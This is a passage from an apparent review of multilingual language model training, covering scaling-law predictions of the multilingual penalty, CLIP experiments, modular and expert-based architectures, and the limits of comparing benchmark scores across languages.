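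The kind of text used for further training also matters. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) reports that training on a very large collection of translated text improved translation for low-resource languages. This training also gave the best results on a classification test covering more than 1,500 languages, but accuracy fell on another.

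None of these studies compares all three options on the same language with the same text. For a language with a few hundred million tokens, the evidence favours training an existing model further, with some related text added at the lower end of that range.

### The conditions for a gain

Multilingual training helps most when the target language has very little text. In the 252-language experiments, the gains were clear at 1 million tokens, depended on model size at 10 million, and had turned into losses by 100 million. Two recent studies with small datasets found similar patterns. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) trained models on the kind of language that children hear and read. Single-language models generally did better on grammar than a multilingual one, except in four of the languages with the least data. *Learning from Child-Directed Speech in Two-Language Scenarios* (2026) found that bilingual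 training in French and English also helped most when data was scarce. Larger models should keep benefiting up to larger amounts of target-language data, which would fit the gain for Northern Sámi at 75 million tokens.

The model also needs enough text from other languages to help, but not so much that it uses up the model's capacity. For a language with 1 million tokens, adding 10 million tokens from other languages did not help, and adding 1 billion helped less than adding 100 million. With this little data, similar languages are the safest choice. When the target language has more text, Foroutan and colleagues' results suggest that a large and varied corpus such as English can be just as useful.

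The benefit also depends on the task. Knowledge and reasoning can carry over from other languages more easily than spelling or grammar, and in the French and English study, bilingual training helped models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Local knowledge may carry over less well. *YoNER* (2026) tested how well models find names in Yorùbá text. When the training and test text came from the same source, a Yorùbá-only model beat a multilingual African one on average. It did better on films and radio, where many names are specific to Yorùbá culture, but was less competitive on the Bible and Wikipedia.

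## Does the penalty shrink as models grow?

Most of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many widely used models are far larger. It is unclear whether the penalty for training on many languages matters in those models, because published scaling laws give conflicting predictions about how it changes with size. The evidence suggests that the gap between a multilingual and a single-language model shrinks as both grow, and can even reverse, if the target language keeps the same amount of text when other languages are added. When the total amount of text is fixed, adding languages leaves less text for the target language, and part of the gap remains because extra parameters can't replace the missing text.

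### What each law predicts

In the translation law of Fernandes and colleagues, a multilingual model with N parameters has a loss above that of a single-language model of the same size by

gap = b_1 × N^(−α) × (f(p)^(−α) − 1)

The bracketed term doesn't depend on model size N, so the gap shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). With α = 0.35, each tenfold increase in model size cuts the gap by 55%.

In FamilyLaw, the share multiplies the whole loss:

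gap = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × (p^(−γ) − 1)

The ratio of the two losses is p^(−γ) at every model size. As N grows, the difference between them shrinks toward (E + B/D^β) × (p^(−γ) − 1), not toward zero.

The ATLAS law for the number of languages gives two answers. If both models train on D_t tokens of the target language, the gap is

gap = A/N^α × (K^φ − 1) − B/D_t^β × (1 − K^ψ)

The first term, the cost of sharing the model, shrinks as N grows, and the second, the benefit of transfer, does not. If both models instead train on the same total number of tokens, D, each language gets only D/K, and the gap becomes

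gap = A/N^α × (K^φ − 1) + B/D^β × (K^(β+ψ) − 1)

Here the second term is a cost, because β + ψ is positive.

The table works out all four cases for a model trained on equal shares of four languages. It uses the Chinchilla constants throughout, an effective fraction of 0.25, a γ of 0.1, and the fitted ATLAS values of 0.11 for φ and −0.04 for ψ. The single-language model trains on 100 billion tokens, except in the translation column, which assumes unlimited text.

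| Parameters | Translation law | FamilyLaw | ATLAS, same total tokens | ATLAS, same target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 billion | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 100 billion | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.11 | −0.01 |

The constants come from different experiments, so the trend down each column is more informative than the differences between columns. In the last column, the multilingual model starts to perform better at about 140 billion parameters.

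Developers usually train larger models on more text, which changes how the gap depends on model size. If both models train on 20 tokens per parameter in total, going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters cuts the ATLAS gap from 0.26 to 0.05, but the FamilyLaw gap just from 0.38 to 0.29. Only FamilyLaw therefore predicts a substantial gap for very large, well-trained models, because in it the share also multiplies the irreducible loss. That loss is a fragile basis for a forecast, since its fitted value was close to zero for Slavic and Indic.

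A small gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in parameters. Under the translation law, the multilingual model with 100 billion parameters has the same loss as a dedicated model with only 25 billion.

### Does the ratio of losses really stay constant?

The best evidence for a constant ratio comes from He and colleagues, who found that the relative penalty barely changed between models of 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters trained on the same mixtures. When the shares were proportional to the amount of available text, the five language families' losses averaged 20.3% above those of single-family models at the smaller size and 19.6% above at the larger. With a sampling temperature of 2, the figures were 19.0% and 19.4%.

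But all these models trained on 50 billion tokens, so the larger ones had much less text per parameter. At a share of 7.9%, Indic had about 4 billion tokens, or 46 per parameter in the smaller model and about 3 in the larger one.

If missing text were the only problem, cutting a language from 50 billion tokens to 4 billion would raise the loss by 13% at 85 million parameters and by 16% at 1.2 billion, under the Chinchilla constants. The percentage rises with model size because the missing text adds the same amount to a smaller total loss. If the measured ratio stays constant while the part due to missing text grows, the part due to sharing the model must be shrinking.

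### Do larger models transfer more between languages?

Longpre and colleagues measured the penalty more directly by comparing multilingual models with single-language models of the same size and training length. They varied model size with training fixed at 25 billion tokens, and training length with size fixed at 2 billion parameters. The relative increase in loss was larger with more languages, and smaller with larger models and, to a lesser extent, longer training. These results are averages over languages, so they don't show whether the penalty declined for each one.

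The team also tracked the transfer scores of individual language pairs across model sizes, where a negative score means that the second language does harm. For pairs that help each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, the score rose modestly as models grew. The improvement was larger for pairs that interfere in small models, such as English and Chinese, whose scores moved closer to zero. Longer training had much less effect on which pairs were compatible, since the difference between helpful and harmful pairs appeared early and stayed about the same.

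The law for the number of languages predicts a rise of this kind. With two languages, the score is zero when the cost of sharing the model equals the benefit of transfer:

A/N^α × (2^φ − 1) = B/D_t^β × (1 − 2^ψ)

With the fitted exponents, this happens when the model-size term is about a third of the data term. Making the model larger shrinks the model-size term and so raises the score. With unlimited model size, the average score would be about 0.34, so each language would need 17% less text than it would alone. The averages measured at 2 billion parameters were negative, so a typical pair was still well short of that point.

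### A reversal in image-text models

The clearest case of a penalty disappearing comes from CLIP models, which match images with captions. A CLIP model has one encoder for images and one for text, and training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained some CLIP models on English captions alone and others on captions from around the world, 44% of which were in English.

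Some models trained on worldwide data processed 2.3 times as many image-caption pairs (29 billion instead of 13 billion), which kept the number of English pairs about the same. The table shows accuracy in English on ImageNet, a test of naming the main object in a photograph, and on two broader sets of tests. ViT-L/14 is the smaller image encoder and ViT-H/14 is the larger.

| Encoder | Captions | Pairs processed | ImageNet | 26 tests | 37 tests |
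|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 billion | 79.5 | 69.5 | 66.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8 | 67.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 billion | 80.4 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 71.1 | 67.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 74.5 | 69.6 |

Adding other languages to a fixed amount of English data made the smaller model worse in English and the larger one better. Adding English data also improved the larger model's results in other languages. Its score on ImageNet labels translated into 280 languages rose from 49.9 to 50.2, and its average accuracy at finding the right image for a caption in 36 languages rose from 46.9 to 51.5.

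This is the sign change that the ATLAS law predicts when the target text is held constant. When the total was held constant instead, the larger model lost 0.9 points on ImageNet, though this penalty may have been smaller than in a small model. In a separate comparison with a much smaller encoder and equal numbers of pairs, worldwide captions lowered the ImageNet score from 67.5 to 64.7. The small encoder made about 9% more errors with worldwide captions, while the largest model made about 5% more.

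Chuang and colleagues conclude that the curse of multilinguality results from insufficient scaling, but their experiments show that data selection also matters. With worldwide captions, their smallest model initially scored 61.1. Adjusting how heavily common concepts could dominate the data in each language recovered 3.6 points without adding parameters.

The evidence for the reversal comes from only two model sizes. The team also processed the extra pairs in larger training batches, and larger batches can themselves help a CLIP model because it has to distinguish each caption from more alternatives. But the smaller model was trained with the same larger batches and still got worse, so batch size alone doesn't explain the difference. The result may not carry over to language models, because they must produce correct sentences in every language, while a caption model mainly has to recognise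 what a text describes.

### Which languages gain from size?

Average performance across languages can improve while some languages fall further behind. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) tested two CLIP models in 13 languages. The larger model's image encoder had about seven times as many parameters, and its text encoder was also larger. For 210 street scenes and 11 words such as "bus" and "bicycle", the researchers located the part of the image that the model associated with each word and measured its overlap with the region for the English word, on a scale from 0 to 1.

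Agreement with English was higher for high-resource languages than for Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish, by 0.114 in the smaller model and 0.143 in the larger. In the larger model, overlap fell by 0.056 for Basque and 0.076 for Luxembourgish, but rose by 0.033 for Arabic and 0.039 for Chinese. De Curtò and colleagues suggest that Basque and Luxembourgish had too little training text, while the problem for Arabic and Chinese was a tokenizer that splits their words into many pieces. On this account, a larger model can compensate for the tokenizer but not for a lack of training text.

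That fits the scaling laws, in which a larger N does not change the data term. But the test is indirect because it measures agreement with the model's own English answers, so a language can fall behind simply because the English answers changed more. The test also had no single-language model for comparison. The smaller model divides images into squares of 32 pixels and the larger into squares of 14, which makes their overlaps hard to compare.

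### Adding parameters that languages do not share

If the problem is competition for parameters, a developer can give each language some parameters of its own instead of enlarging the shared part. Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, built a model called X-MOD with 270 million shared parameters and a module of 7 million for each language. Finnish text passes through only the shared layers and the Finnish module, so adding languages enlarges the model without increasing the computation per token. About 192 million of the shared parameters are in the vocabulary table, so each language's module adds roughly 9% to the rest of the shared network.

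"Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers" compared X-MOD, which has a separate module for each language, with a model in which all languages shared one module. Both were trained on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages. In one version of the experiment, training increased from 125,000 steps to 269,000 as languages were added, so that the original 13 languages kept the same number of examples. The fully shared model still got worse, which is good evidence of interference between languages, since the original languages had no less training text than before. X-MOD maintained its performance on the original languages and improved on some of them.

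With 75 languages, X-MOD has about 795 million parameters in total, nearly three times as many as the shared model. The experiment therefore shows that extra parameters can remove the penalty with almost no extra computation, but not whether they have to be in separate modules for each language. An ordinary model with 795 million parameters might have done as well, though it would have needed much more computation per token. Separate modules also let a developer add a language later by training only its module and vocabulary, which leaves the original languages unaffected.

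In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) made eight copies of XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each copy, called an expert, on different text. They divided the text either by the words in each document, which produced groups of about equal size, or by pairing languages with similar grammar. They compared the experts with a single copy trained on all 16 languages with the same total number of tokens. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

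| Model | Average, 10.5 billion tokens | Average, 21 billion tokens | English, 10.5 billion | Hindi, 10.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 12.97 | 12.68 | 12.88 | 14.28 |
| Eight experts, grouped by words | 12.70 | 12.33 | 12.93 | 14.86 |
| Eight experts, paired languages | 12.19 | 11.77 | 12.78 | 11.25 |

The paired experts beat the single model in all 16 languages, by an average of about 0.06 in loss after 10.5 billion tokens and 0.07 after 21 billion. Some of that gain may come from a change in the data mixture rather than from separating the parameters. Each expert trained on an eighth of the tokens regardless of how much text its two languages had, which probably gave languages like Hindi a larger share than they had in the single model. The gains fit this explanation, since Hindi improved greatly and English hardly at all. When documents were grouped by their words instead,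 which should keep the overall mixture closer to the single model's, the average gain was only about 0.02. That figure may understate the benefit of separating the parameters, because this grouping can scatter one language's text over several experts.

The team also trained 16 experts on one language each. These did worse than the paired experts in every language except Swahili, which had been paired with the unrelated Vietnamese. Each pair of languages had the same combined number of tokens in both setups, so at most one language in a pair could have gained from extra text. Transfer between similar languages must therefore have outweighed interference in many of the paired experts. Models of this size seem to do better when similar languages share an expert than when every language has its own.

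Mixture-of-experts models learn the division during training by learning which expert should process each token. In Dag and colleagues' experiments, this design removed most of the penalty for adding languages. All three designs support the idea that languages compete for parameters. They also weaken the link between the penalty and model size, because the number of stored parameters can grow while the computation per token stays almost the same.

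### What the scores of current models can show

Trinity Large, released in 2026, uses this design with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are used for each token. Its 17 trillion training tokens included curated text from *ÜberWeb*, which reports that the model does very well on multilingual tests for the compute it used. That makes a severe multilingual penalty at this scale less likely, but there is no single-language version of Trinity to compare it with.

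Comparing a model's scores in different languages doesn't fill that gap. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 65% in Bengali, sharing parameters is only one of several causes of the difference.

The largest cause of the performance gap between languages is probably the amount of text available. FineWeb-2, the web corpus that *ÜberWeb* starts from, has about 1,005 billion tokens of Russian, 39 billion of Bengali and 25 billion of Hindi, counted with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. A model trained only on Hindi would also do worse than one trained only on Russian, so part of the gap between the two languages does not come from multilingual training.

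Even these counts are misleading, because Bengali has more tokens than Hindi but fewer documents. A Bengali document takes about 2,500 tokens on average, compared with 1,100 for Hindi and 850 for French. Bengali documents may be longer, but much of the difference probably comes from a tokenizer that breaks Bengali words into small pieces. Less Bengali text would then fit into the 4,096 tokens these models can process at once.

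The quality of the training text also affects scores. In *ÜberWeb*'s experiments with 3-billion-parameter models, adding translations of randomly chosen English documents barely improved scores in other languages, while adding translations of documents selected for quality raised them by 5.1%. The models were the same size in both cases, so the improvement is not evidence of how capacity is divided among languages. Released models are also trained further after pretraining, on a different language mix, which can widen or narrow the gaps between languages.

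Developers often translate the tests from English, so translation errors lower the scores in other languages, and some questions concern American law or history. Multiple-choice tests can also make the penalty appear to grow with model size. A very small model scores about 25% on four-option questions in every language because it is guessing. As models grow, English scores tend to rise first, so a gap opens between English and Bengali scores even if the losses in the two languages are converging. *ÜberWeb* uses a different scoring method for its smaller runs, partly because multiple-choice scores can be close to chance at that scale.

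Published language shares don't solve the problem either. Longpre and colleagues put the non-English share of Llama 3's training data at 8%, about the same as in *ÜberWeb*'s 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. But Llama 3 and the *ÜberWeb* models trained on different text, so comparing their scores wouldn't show how much of a model's capacity any one language could use.
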